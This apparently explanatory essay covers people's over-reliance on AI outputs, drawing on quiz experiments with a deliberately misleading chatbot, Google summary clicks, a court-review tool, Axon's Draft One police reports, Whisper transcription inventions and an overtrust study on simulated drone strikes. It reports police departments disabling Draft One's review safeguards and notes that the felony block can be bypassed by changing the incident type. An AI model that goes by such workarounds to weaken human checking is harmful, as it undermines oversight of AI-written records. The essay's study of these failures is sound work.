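People accept wrong answers even when a check would take only seconds. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, which anyone can confirm by adding the two prices.

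Some participants could choose to consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers used hidden instructions to make it give the correct answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise, always with a short explanation.

The first experiment involved 359 people in a laboratory. Those who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions, and followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The table compares these results with those of a later online experiment, in which one group received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

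| Group | Correct without the chatbot | Correct when the chatbot was right | Correct when the chatbot was wrong | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 80% |
| Later experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80% |
| Later experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 58% |

The figures for when the chatbot was right or wrong include questions where participants could have opened it but did not, while the last column covers only questions where they did.

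Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. The 80% over-reliance rate overstates how many mistakes the chatbot caused. More than half of the answers were wrong even without the chatbot, and its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway.

In the first experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%, across all questions where the chatbot was set to be wrong. People opened the chatbot on 52.8% of those questions. If it had no effect when it stayed closed, a rough estimate is that it lowered accuracy by 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528) when they opened it. So out of every 100 times people asked and got a wrong answer, they followed it 80 times, including about 27 times when they would otherwise have been right.

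Consulting the chatbot was not a bad strategy, either. It was right about half the time, and people in the first experiment who had access to it averaged around 51% correct, compared with 46% for those without it. If a is the share of questions on which the chatbot is right, access to it helps when

71.0 × a + 31.5 × (1 − a) > 45.8

This is true whenever a is above about 0.36. Even a chatbot that got six out of ten questions wrong would have helped these participants slightly, because they did worse on their own. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

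People's confidence rose from 65% to 77% with access to the chatbot, about twice as much as their accuracy did. It did not fall reliably when they had received more wrong answers. In the later experiment, participants rated their confidence after each question and were about as sure when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

### Effort, feedback and time pressure

Pay and feedback made people better at telling good advice from bad. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20%, and followed slightly more of its correct ones. The fall in both over-reliance and under-reliance suggests better checking, since a rise in general suspicion would have reduced only over-reliance.

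Participants in Shaw and Nave's study still followed 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers after learning, question by question, that it could mislead them. Because the study introduced pay and feedback together, its results don't show which one helped. This matters for analysis tools because an employer can reward accuracy, but a social worker may never learn which of a tool's summaries were wrong.

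The chatbot also helped the motivated group much less. They answered 64% of questions correctly without it and about 63% with it. The 64% comes from a single question per person, so a difference this small means little. The better people are at a task, the more accurate a tool has to be to improve their results. The chatbot would have had to be right on about 53% of the questions for this group to do as well with it as without it.

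In another experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy on questions without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. But the limit had little effect on over-reliance, as people followed 72% of the chatbot's wrong answers with it and 75% without it. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they did find more over-reliance under time pressure, though the estimate was very imprecise.

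Hao-Ping Lee of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues at Microsoft Research asked people about their own thinking when using AI at work. People reported relying on it more when they were short of time or knew little about the subject, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. This is compatible with the result of the timed experiment, since busy people may use a chatbot more often at work without trusting its answers more readily. In the timed experiment, though, people did not use it more often either.

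People with more trust in AI accepted more wrong answers, as in the emissions task. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot could have changed it. But Beck's team asked about attitudes a week beforehand and found much the same pattern. The result also fits the idea that people check less when they expect fewer errors.

"Surrender" describes a state of mind, but these experiments measured only answers. Shaw and Nave counted it as surrender whenever people followed the chatbot's wrong answer, even if they had thought about it carefully and found it convincing. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they argue that AI is now as influential in decisions as intuition and deliberation. Seven puzzles with a deliberately misleading chatbot are weak evidence for that claim, but much better evidence that people often skip a check they could easily make.

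### How often people open the sources behind a summary

Clicks on source links give some idea of how often people check AI outputs outside experiments. Google puts an AI summary above many search results, with links to its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing data from 900 American adults who agreed to share it.

In March 2025, users in a Pew study clicked a link inside the AI summary only 1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of pages with a summary and 15% of pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one.

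PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users* reports data on 68,879 searches, 18% of which produced a summary. That makes about 12,400 summaries and perhaps 120 clicks on their sources, or about one click per 100 summaries. Some of those clicks will have come from people who wanted to read more, so people probably checked the summaries even less often than that.

For many searches, not checking is sensible. Suppose a summary has a 10% chance of being wrong, opening the source would reveal 80% of errors, and a wrong answer would waste two minutes of the user's time. Checking would then save an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 120 ≈ 10 seconds, which is less than it takes to open and read most web pages. Someone looking up the dose of a medicine has far more to lose, but an overall click rate combines such searches with trivial ones, such as looking up an actor's age.

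People can also check a summary without clicking its source link, by using an ordinary search result or what they already know. The gap between 8% and 15% may not be entirely due to the summaries, because Google does not show them at random. They may appear more often for simple questions, where people would have clicked less anyway. The data is also more than a year and a half old. Still, the data shows that a source link by itself led to very few visits.

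### Court reviewers who caught most mistakes

Links to sources can work much better when checking is the reader's job. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an AI tool for checking debt cases. A default judgment, which is unrelated to default software settings, is a ruling that a court can make when the person being sued does not respond.

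Court staff in Los Angeles have an average of about four minutes to check each request for such a judgment, in files of about 55 pages, against more than a dozen legal requirements. Researchers audited a sample of 92 requests against some of these requirements and found that six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The court had rejected none of the 92 on those requirements. The staff were working without AI, so automation bias does not explain why they missed these defects.

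The tool assesses whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the evidence. A reader can click a quotation to see the original page, usually with the passage highlighted. As with linked passages in a recording, the reader can check a statement without going through the whole file.

Worledge's team trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Only some students had the tool. Each group produced 204 case reviews and decided on seven requirements in each, for a total of 1,428 decisions per group. The counts below are calculated from the reported rates, so some are approximate.

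| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| Defects missed (of 89) | 22 | 14 |
| Valid items wrongly rejected (of 1,339) | About 144 | About 76 |
| Average time per requirement | About 49 seconds | About 37 seconds |

Reviewers with the tool were faster and more accurate. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from rejecting fewer valid items, which matters less to someone facing an unjustified debt judgment than catching a defect does. The reviewers also caught more defects, but that difference is less certain because there were only 89 defects.

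Worledge and colleagues report that reviewers caught most of the tool's mistakes. They also found some over-reliance, where reviewers accepted a wrong recommendation on a decision that people without the tool had made correctly. This happened in only a few cases for each requirement, and the gains from following correct recommendations outweighed the errors.

The tool alone would have been right about 92.7% of the time, one point less than the reviewers who used it, and the researchers did not find that difference statistically significant. If the reviewers caught most of the tool's mistakes, they must also have overruled it when it was right. Of the 1,428 decisions, the tool got about 104 wrong and the reviewers about 90. Even if the reviewers had accepted half of the tool's 104 wrong recommendations, their other 38 mistakes would have come from rejecting correct ones. That puts under-reliance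 at 3% or more, enough to cancel most of what they gained by catching errors.

Several things could explain why these reviewers did so much better than people with the puzzle chatbot. They had training, a checklist and a citation for each claim, and they knew that their task was to review. The tool made mistakes because the documents were difficult, whereas Shaw and Nave deliberately chose tempting wrong answers. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which of these mattered most.

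The website used in the court experiment had its own default setting, which marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied when the ten minutes ran out. About 94% of the requirements were satisfied, so this default was usually right and would have helped whichever group ran out of time more often. If that was the slower group without the tool, as is probable, the experiment slightly understates how much the tool improved accuracy.

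The students were new to this work and used the tool for only one session. Experienced staff might catch more of its mistakes, or might stop opening the citations after the tool had been right in a few hundred cases. They would also have four minutes per case instead of ten. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study of regular use at the court.

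## When a tool withholds or deletes the raw data

The law students in the court experiment could check a claim by clicking on it, because the court still had the file and the website let them open it. Other readers are less lucky. Suppose a manager opens a month-old interview summary and doubts one sentence in it. Any of these problems could prevent a proper check:

- Someone has deleted the recording, or the software did so automatically.
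- The recording exists, but the manager's account cannot open it.
- The manager can play the recording but has only the final summary, because nobody kept the tool's original version. An error could have come from the tool or from the worker who edited its text.
- The manager has all the material but lacks the time or skill to compare it.

An AI tool can have settings for whether the raw data is deleted, who can access it, and whether original versions are stored. Few readers of the summary will learn what the defaults are. Police reports and medical notes are the best-documented examples.

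### How Draft One writes a police report

Axon, which makes the Taser, is the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. Its software Draft One writes police reports from the cameras' recordings. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and another program transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can have a language model turn the transcript into a narrative.

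The model does not use the images. If an officer saw a knife but nobody mentioned it, the draft will omit it unless the officer adds it. Where information is missing, Draft One sometimes inserts a placeholder in brackets, which the officer has to replace or remove before submitting the report.

Many people who rely on a police report were not at the scene. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that the report is often the only official account of an incident, and that it influences charges, detention before trial and plea bargains.

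The ACLU (2024) explains that the transcription software can get words wrong or add words nobody said, and that the language model can then get facts wrong when it writes the narrative. In Heber City, Utah, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background (local news report, quoted in Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*, 2026).

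Axon advertises that Draft One's "creativity is turned off" to prevent speculation. That setting would not have helped in Heber City, because the film's dialogue was on the recording. Readers would recognize the frog as an error, but a threat from a crime drama on the same television could easily have stayed in the report.

### Draft One's default settings

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised on 18 May, describes what administrators can change. These are the settings that matter most for checking.

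| Setting | If nobody changes it | What an administrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the original AI draft | Off | Turn storage on |
| Viewing footage, for newly created roles | Prohibited | Allow it |
| Drafts about felonies or arrests | Blocked | Allow either or both |
| Planted errors | Not inserted | Add absurd sentences that the officer must remove |
| Minimum edits | Not required | Require or recommend changes to 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words |

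By default, a user with a newly created role can read the transcript and generate a draft, but cannot watch the video or hear the audio until an administrator allows it. That user can check the draft only against the transcript, which is also AI output. If a witness says "he didn't have a knife" and the software transcribes this as "he did have a knife", a draft that says he had a knife will match the transcript, so the check won't reveal the error.

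The guide gives no reason for this default, but the obvious one is the sensitivity of the footage. Body cameras often film people in distress, and withholding such material from accounts that may not need it is normal security practice. The default applies only to new roles, so a department that set up its roles years ago may never encounter it.

An officer with normal access is much better able to check the draft. Three Axon programs include Draft One. In Axon Evidence, the recording and its transcript appear beside the draft, and in the other two, the officer opens them by clicking a camera icon. The officer was usually at the scene as well, so missing data rarely explains a mistake that gets through.

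Lack of time is a more likely reason. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, found that reviewing the drafts used up some of the time saved by generating them, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. A sergeant in Heber City says the software saves him six to eight hours a week. The departments may write different kinds of reports, but an officer can also save more time by checking less.

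### Safeguards that departments can switch off

The block on felonies and arrests is a cautious default. Police Magazine reported that when Axon launched Draft One, the company said the block would let departments gain experience on less serious reports first. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, went further and allowed the software only for incidents without a criminal charge.

The block works only if officers describe the incident honestly, because they enter the incident type, the charge level and whether they made an arrest. Axon notes that the activity log would show if an officer was refused a draft and then changed the incident type to get one, but someone would have to read the log to notice.

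The planted errors are meant to show whether officers read their drafts. One of Axon's examples is a spy network that turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". Officers cannot submit the report until they remove the errors. In Colorado, police in Arvada and Westminster had disabled this feature by August 2025, while the Frederick and Wheat Ridge departments used it (Westword, 2025).

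Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) describes documents obtained by the journalist Tekendra Parmar that show departments also turned off the features that label a report as AI-written.

The minimum-edit rule counts moved words as changes. In a 400-word draft, an officer could meet a 10% requirement by moving two 20-word sentences, without correcting anything. An administrator can also set the rule to warn officers who have made too few changes but still let them submit the report.

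Before submitting or copying a full draft, an officer must type their name under a statement that they have reviewed the draft in detail. But the software lets officers copy up to half of a draft without signing, 250 characters at a time.

About three quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers and so have very few IT staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. A department of that size will probably leave most of these settings at their defaults. It would then have the protection of the felony block, but no planted errors and no record of what the AI wrote.

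### Why the original draft matters

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation of Draft One based on public records from police departments. EFF's main complaint was that the software did not keep the AI's draft. Officers edited the text in a browser window and copied it into their report, and the original disappeared when they closed the window. If the final report contained a false statement, anyone checking it had to rely on the officer's memory to determine whether the officer or the AI had written it.

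Axon did this deliberately. EFF quotes a product manager who told a roundtable that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors, who may have to hand over relevant records to the defence. Another Axon manager argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version of a report.

The comparison between a Draft One draft and an officer's own rough drafts is weaker than it sounds. An officer's rough drafts show one person changing their mind, while a Draft One draft comes from a company's software, and the officer is supposed to check it. EFF gives the example of someone who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show they are listening. If the final report says the person agreed with the officer, it matters whether that interpretation came from the officer or the language model.

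The footage still allows a lawyer to show that a statement is false, as long as the department has kept it. What the footage cannot reveal is how well officers check their drafts. Suppose an auditor compares 1,000 final reports with the recordings and finds 40 errors that must have come from the AI. That result is compatible with very different rates of over-reliance:

- If the drafts contained 100 errors, officers corrected 60 of them, and over-reliance was 40%.
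- If the drafts contained 44 errors, officers corrected only four, and over-reliance was 91%.

The final reports could be identical in both cases. Without the drafts, the auditor does not know how many errors they contained, so a department with careful officers cannot prove it.

Axon's *FAQ* (June 2025) describes using a language model to compare drafts with the submitted reports and summarise what officers had changed. The model removed personal details, and departments could withdraw. This is compatible with the product manager's account if the comparison took place before the draft disappeared and Axon stored only the summary. Even so, Axon could learn how officers edited its drafts while defence lawyers could not see any of them.

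In its reply to critics, Axon wrote that its safeguards make the use of Draft One "visible at every stage". The software logs when an officer requests a draft and when they sign the statement. Those entries show that an officer used AI, but not what it wrote.

A department's ability to find the reports it had written with Draft One could depend on a setting. Palm Beach County required each of these reports to end with a sentence about Draft One, and its staff found more than 3,000 of them with a keyword search. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such requirement and told EFF that they could not produce a list. In Frederick, a sergeant said the department could find the reports while the automatic disclosure was on, but not after switching it off. According to EFF, Axon kept its own list and gave the Frederick department a copy when asked.

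Some of this criticism is now out of date. By May 2026, administrators could produce a report on Draft One use by every officer in the department. EFF had found no way to do this the year before.

### California's law on AI-written reports

EFF wrote in July 2025 that Draft One could not comply with SB 524, a California bill, because it would require police to keep the AI's first draft. The bill passed that year and is now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, which a legal database listed as in force as of 24 August 2026.

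The law applies to software that drafts narratives from body-camera or in-car recordings, or from an officer's dictation. Each agency must have a policy that requires such reports to name every AI program used, to state prominently that AI wrote them fully or in part, and to carry the officer's signature confirming that the facts are correct. The agency must keep the first draft, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage they used, for as long as it keeps the official report.

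The law also limits vendors to using the information for the agency's purposes or under a court order, though they may access it to fix problems, reduce bias or improve accuracy.

Under a separate clause, the AI's draft does not count as the officer's statement, which addresses part of the problem that worried Axon's product manager. A defence lawyer who obtains the draft can show what the officer changed, but cannot treat the AI's wording as something the officer said.

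Axon planned to release a feature in December 2025 that keeps original drafts, which it said supported new legislation. The feature is off by default so that the software doesn't start storing drafts before a department has updated its retention rules. That is sensible in a state without such a law, but a California department that uses Draft One and leaves the feature off is not keeping the drafts the law requires, unless it saves them some other way.

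Turning storage on may not be enough to keep drafts, because another setting deletes each draft when the department deletes the recordings it was based on. This would remove drafts too early in departments that keep reports longer than recordings, and Axon warns those departments not to use the setting.

Even with a stored draft, a reviewer cannot always tell where a statement came from. Officers can type or dictate extra details for the AI to include, and Axon does not store these notes. If the draft contains a statement that is not on the recording, it could have come from the officer's notes or from the model, and the log shows only whether the officer supplied any notes. Departments can also let officers generate a draft from notes alone, with no recording, which leaves no raw data to compare the draft with later.

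California's rule is stricter than Utah's, which requires a disclaimer and a statement that the officer checked the report (EFF). Prosecutors in King County, Washington, decided not to accept police narratives written with the help of AI.

### Invented sentences in Whisper transcripts

By default, Draft One keeps the recording, at least for a time, but not the AI's draft. Nabla, which makes software for writing medical notes, deleted its recordings.

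*OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press investigation, reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a tool from Nabla that transcribes and summarises consultations. Nabla had based the tool on Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, and erased the audio for what its chief technology officer called "data safety reasons".

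This was a concern because researchers had found that Whisper sometimes made up text. A team including Allison Koenecke of Cornell and Mona Sloane of the University of Virginia ran more than 13,000 short clips through it. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings made for research on aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke. According to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. The researchers classed 38% of these made-up passages as harmful, for example because they described violence or gave a false impression of authority.

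Burke and Schellmann counted 187 invented passages, so about 71 were harmful. In one clip, a speaker talked about a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. Another transcript mentioned a nonexistent medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

A rate of 1% sounds low, but it applies to short clips. Suppose a consultation is as long as 60 of them, and each has an independent 1% chance of an invention. The chance of at least one is

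1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

For a recording of 160 clips, the chance of at least one invention would be 80%. This may explain why people who worked with longer recordings gave Burke and Schellmann much higher figures. One researcher had found inventions in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings, and a developer had found them in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts. These are individual accounts, not controlled studies. Inventions also probably cluster in difficult recordings, which would make the 45% estimate too high for an ordinary consultation.

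Pauses seem to make the problem worse. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Koenecke's team found more invented text in recordings with long pauses or little speech. Medical consultations have many pauses, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

Other researchers have tested Whisper on recordings that contain no speech, so any text it produces is invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% for the same version on its own test set. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on the sounds and the test conditions.

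Much of the text in the earlier study was made up of subtitle phrases, fillers, applause markers and the like. A doctor would probably notice "[applause]" in a medical note. Aparin and colleagues also adjusted the model's internal signals, which greatly reduced their rate but slightly reduced accuracy on real speech. The model still produced text for 27.3% of the recordings without speech.

Keeping the audio does not help deaf and hard-of-hearing people unless someone else checks the captions against it. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs a technology programme at Gallaudet University, told the Associated Press that these users cannot tell which parts of a caption are invented.

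### Nabla's reply

Former OpenAI engineer William Saunders summed up the objection to Nabla's practice: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla (2024) replied two days after the Associated Press story with several arguments of varying strength.

Nabla pointed out that it did not use Whisper as OpenAI had released it. It had spent three years and $5 million building its own version, trained on 7,000 hours of hand-annotated medical consultations. In a second post, Nabla reported running the 187 clips in which Whisper had invented text through its own model. Reviewers compared the results with the correct transcripts three times and found no invented text.

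This is good evidence that Nabla had fixed Whisper's known failures, but weaker evidence that its model had none of its own. The 187 clips were the ones on which Whisper had gone wrong, and another model might go wrong on different clips. If Nabla's model invented text in 1% of clips, and these had nothing to do with Whisper's failures, the chance of finding none in 187 clips would be

0.99¹⁸⁷ ≈ 15%

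Two related models would probably do poorly on some of the same clips, so the result is more reassuring than this calculation suggests. Running all 13,000 clips would have been a better test.

Nabla also described an automated check that splits each note into single facts and uses a language model to test whether the transcript and the patient's background information support them. It accepts only facts for which it finds definite proof. This could catch a diagnosis that the note-writing model added.

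However, the check compares the note with the transcript, not the audio. If the transcript contains an invented medicine, the check would count the same medicine in the note as supported. Police users have the same problem when they can read the transcript but not play the footage. The check would also miss an allergy that the patient mentions but the note leaves out, because it only checks facts that appear in the note.

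Nabla's best argument is that the doctor who reviews the note also saw the patient. The review usually happens soon after the visit, so the doctor remembers it as well as they would if they were writing the note themselves. A doctor who has just prescribed ibuprofen is unlikely to overlook "hyperactivated antibiotics" in the note. Participants in the emissions experiment had no such memory to check the AI's figures against.

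Memory helps less with small mistakes. A doctor at the end of a full day may not remember whether a patient said the pain had lasted two weeks or three, and the note will look right either way. Burke and Schellmann also reported that Nabla required clinicians to edit and approve notes quickly, but that this could change. Without that review, the argument about memory would no longer apply.

Nabla wrote that in 9 million consultations, users had never reported invented text as a significant problem, but users can only report what they notice. If one note in 1,000 contained a plausible invention that the doctor missed, there would be 9,000 such notes and no complaints about them. Nabla also tracks how clinicians edit their notes, which it calls "a precise measure of real-world performance", but neither post gives the share of notes that clinicians corrected. Even that figure would reflect only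 the errors they found. Measuring the errors they missed would require a sample of notes whose recordings had been kept.

### Privacy as a reason to delete

Nabla said it deleted audio because storing every consultation by default would create "more ethics and privacy problems than it would solve". It said its clinicians overwhelmingly agreed.

The privacy argument for deleting recordings of medical visits is serious. A good doctor leaves a patient's remark about a brother's drinking or a colleague's affair out of the medical note, but the recording keeps it in the patient's own voice. A hacker could steal millions of recordings from a company that keeps them, and deleting them removes that risk. Some patients may also say less if they know the recording will still exist next year.

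Patients can object to a recording being shared, as well as to its being stored. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told the Associated Press that she had refused to sign a form allowing a health network to share audio of her child's appointment with technology companies. Deleting the audio afterwards would not fully meet that objection, since a company would still have processed it.

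Clinicians may also want recordings deleted because they could help a patient who sues. Nabla does not mention this motive, and there is no evidence that it influenced the decision. It would be much closer to Axon's worry about disclosure than to a concern for patients.

Privacy is a much weaker reason for deleting a Draft One draft. The police already have the footage, which reveals far more about the people in it than a few hundred words of text. Keeping the draft slightly increases what could leak, but it preserves the only direct evidence of what the AI wrote.

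Nabla deleted audio recordings by default. According to its reply, a clinician could keep the audio of a particular visit if the employer's policy allowed it and the patient consented. This gives patients a say that automatic storage would not. But the clinician has to decide before anyone knows the recording will be needed. If the note contains a mistake that nobody notices for six months, the visit will probably have seemed ordinary at the time.

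By then, the note's reader may be a specialist at another hospital who was not at the visit and has no recording of it. The specialist has to decide from the note alone whether the patient really said what it reports.

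## How people judge outputs they cannot check

A specialist who has only another hospital's medical note can judge it by how well it reads, how detailed it is and how sure it sounds. The specialist might also consider the reputation of the tool that produced it and anything they remember about the patient. Researchers have tested how people use such clues, though mostly with quizzes, police reports and simulations.

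### A robot's advice on drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photos of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photo then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

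Participants could look at the photo for as long as they wanted, but this did not help because only the missing symbol showed who was there. After they had answered and rated their confidence, a robot gave its opinion. The robot said it could make mistakes, but it had not analysed the photos. It disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds, regardless of whether the participant was right. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire. They never learned which of their answers were correct.

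| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 people online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI* reported that two-thirds of subjects let the AI influence them, but the paper's percentages are shares of decisions, not of people. Each participant faced about six disagreements with the AI, so nearly everyone may have deferred to it at least once, or a minority may never have deferred.

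When two judges disagree on a question with two possible answers, it makes sense to follow the one who is right more often. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Given those ratings, it made sense for them to change their answers when the robot disagreed, but they were wrong to believe that the robot was better than they were.

In principle, they could have noticed this from how often it disagreed. If a participant is right with probability p and a robot with probability q, and their errors are independent, then

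chance of disagreement = p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q

Someone who is right 72% of the time should expect a robot that is right 90% of the time to disagree with them in 32% of rounds, or about four out of 12. The robot in the study disagreed in six. But the students' average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. Someone who thinks they are right 55% of the time would expect the same 90%-accurate robot to disagree in 46% of rounds, or about five or six out of 12, so six disagreements would look normal. The confidence scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely", so 55 is not exactly a probability, but people who underestimate their own accuracy will still find it hard to spot a useless adviser.

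Many participants changed their answer to match the robot's without being convinced. In the first experiment, the average confidence of those who changed was 49 before the robot spoke and 48 afterwards. When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points in both experiments, though its agreement was no more informative than its disagreement.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people changed 67.9% of their answers when a talking, gesturing humanoid disagreed, and 65.1% when a plain machine displayed its verdict in a text box. People who considered the robot more intelligent changed their answers more often, but they rated its intelligence after the task, so changing their answers may have led them to rate it higher.

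Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble military procedure. They also made it difficult enough to leave people unsure. The results therefore describe what people do when they are already in doubt. People are probably in doubt less often about a summary of a meeting they attended than about one of a meeting they missed.

### The belief that AI makes no mistakes

Some people follow an AI because of what they think of AI in general. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants looked at scanning results and picked out a suspected terrorist. Of those who learned that an AI had named person C, 35% picked C, compared with practically nobody in the group that heard nothing from an AI.

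An AI's unexplained verdict made C the most popular choice of suspect, though hardly anyone would have chosen C otherwise and nearly two thirds of the group still did not. Everyone who picked C said afterwards that they trusted AI and believed it made no mistakes. One wrote that "advanced artificial intelligence cannot be wrong". Because they gave these reasons after choosing, some may have been justifying a guess.

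### Explanations and their length

Language models rarely give an answer without an explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these explanations. They gave 308 people eight difficult questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a ready-made answer from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether it had an explanation, and whether it had links to sources.

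Participants who had no links rated how well Theta justified its answers from 1 to 7. Explanations of correct answers scored 5.52 on average, and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. Without an explanation, the scores were below 3. People evidently valued having an explanation, whether or not the answer was correct.

Longer explanations also make people more confident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), participants saw a question and a language model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. They had no sources and could not see the probability the model assigned to the answer. Most lacked the expertise to answer the harder questions on their own.

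The study measures how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones by pairing a random right answer with a random wrong one and checking which was rated more likely to be correct. Guessing would favour the right answer in 50% of pairs. Participants who saw the models' default explanations favoured it in about 59–60%, while the models' internal probabilities favoured it in 75–78%. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

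In a further experiment, the researchers kept the answers the same and varied the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, short ones 24 to 34, and the barest about nine. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did so in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% of pairs with the barest.

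People overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the choice of questions may have contributed. The researchers wanted a wide range of difficulty, and the two models that answered these questions were right only 50–55% of the time, so anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been overconfident. The models are also old. The evidence for an effect of length is stronger, because people saw the same answers with more or fewer words around them.

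Output length is often a default setting. A social worker who leaves a summary template on "detailed" may therefore make the manager more confident in the summary without making it more accurate. This extrapolates from findings on quiz questions, and a detailed summary can also contain facts that help a knowledgeable reader spot an error.

### How sure the AI sounds

Steyvers and colleagues also varied whether the explanation for the same answer began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For every model tested, participants' estimates were higher when the opening expressed more confidence.

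It makes sense to listen when an adviser admits doubt, as long as the adviser is more likely to be wrong when it does. Here the two were not connected, because the researchers had told the models which phrase to use. When the researchers looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability, participants' estimates were closer to the model's actual accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

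Their own answers did not improve, though. Someone who learns that answer A on a multiple-choice test is doubtful still doesn't know whether to choose B, C or D. A specialist who reads an honest warning on a medical note would be in a similar position, but could phone the other hospital or ask the patient.

Other studies have tested highlighting uncertain passages or adding phrases of doubt. Kim and colleagues summarise several of them and report that some kinds of expressed doubt helped people rely on the right answers while others did not.

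### Police supervisors who rated AI-drafted reports

Police supervisors approve reports about events they often did not see. Adams et al. recruited 92 supervisors, all sergeants or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. The supervisors rated 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of which officers had drafted with Draft One, according to the ACLU. They did not know which 20 these were, and their guesses were no more accurate than a coin flip.

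Published accounts of the study mention only the reports, not the footage behind them. Without the footage, a supervisor cannot tell whether a suspect said the words in the report. A low accuracy rating therefore means that the report seemed inaccurate, perhaps because two details conflicted or events happened in an unlikely order. Ian Adams, one of the researchers and a former police officer, uses the term "perceived accuracy" in a summary that the ACLU quotes.

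AI-drafted reports scored lower on this measure. The estimated effect would move a report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The ACLU takes this to mean that experienced managers recognise that AI makes reports less accurate, but the ratings cannot show that the AI-drafted reports contained more errors.

The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The difference in perceived accuracy had a p-value of 0.038, which is unimpressive when a study tests several qualities, and the combined quality score showed no difference. All six separate estimates favoured the conventional reports. If they were independent, they would all point the same way by chance only 3% of the time. But a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities, so the six results are weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

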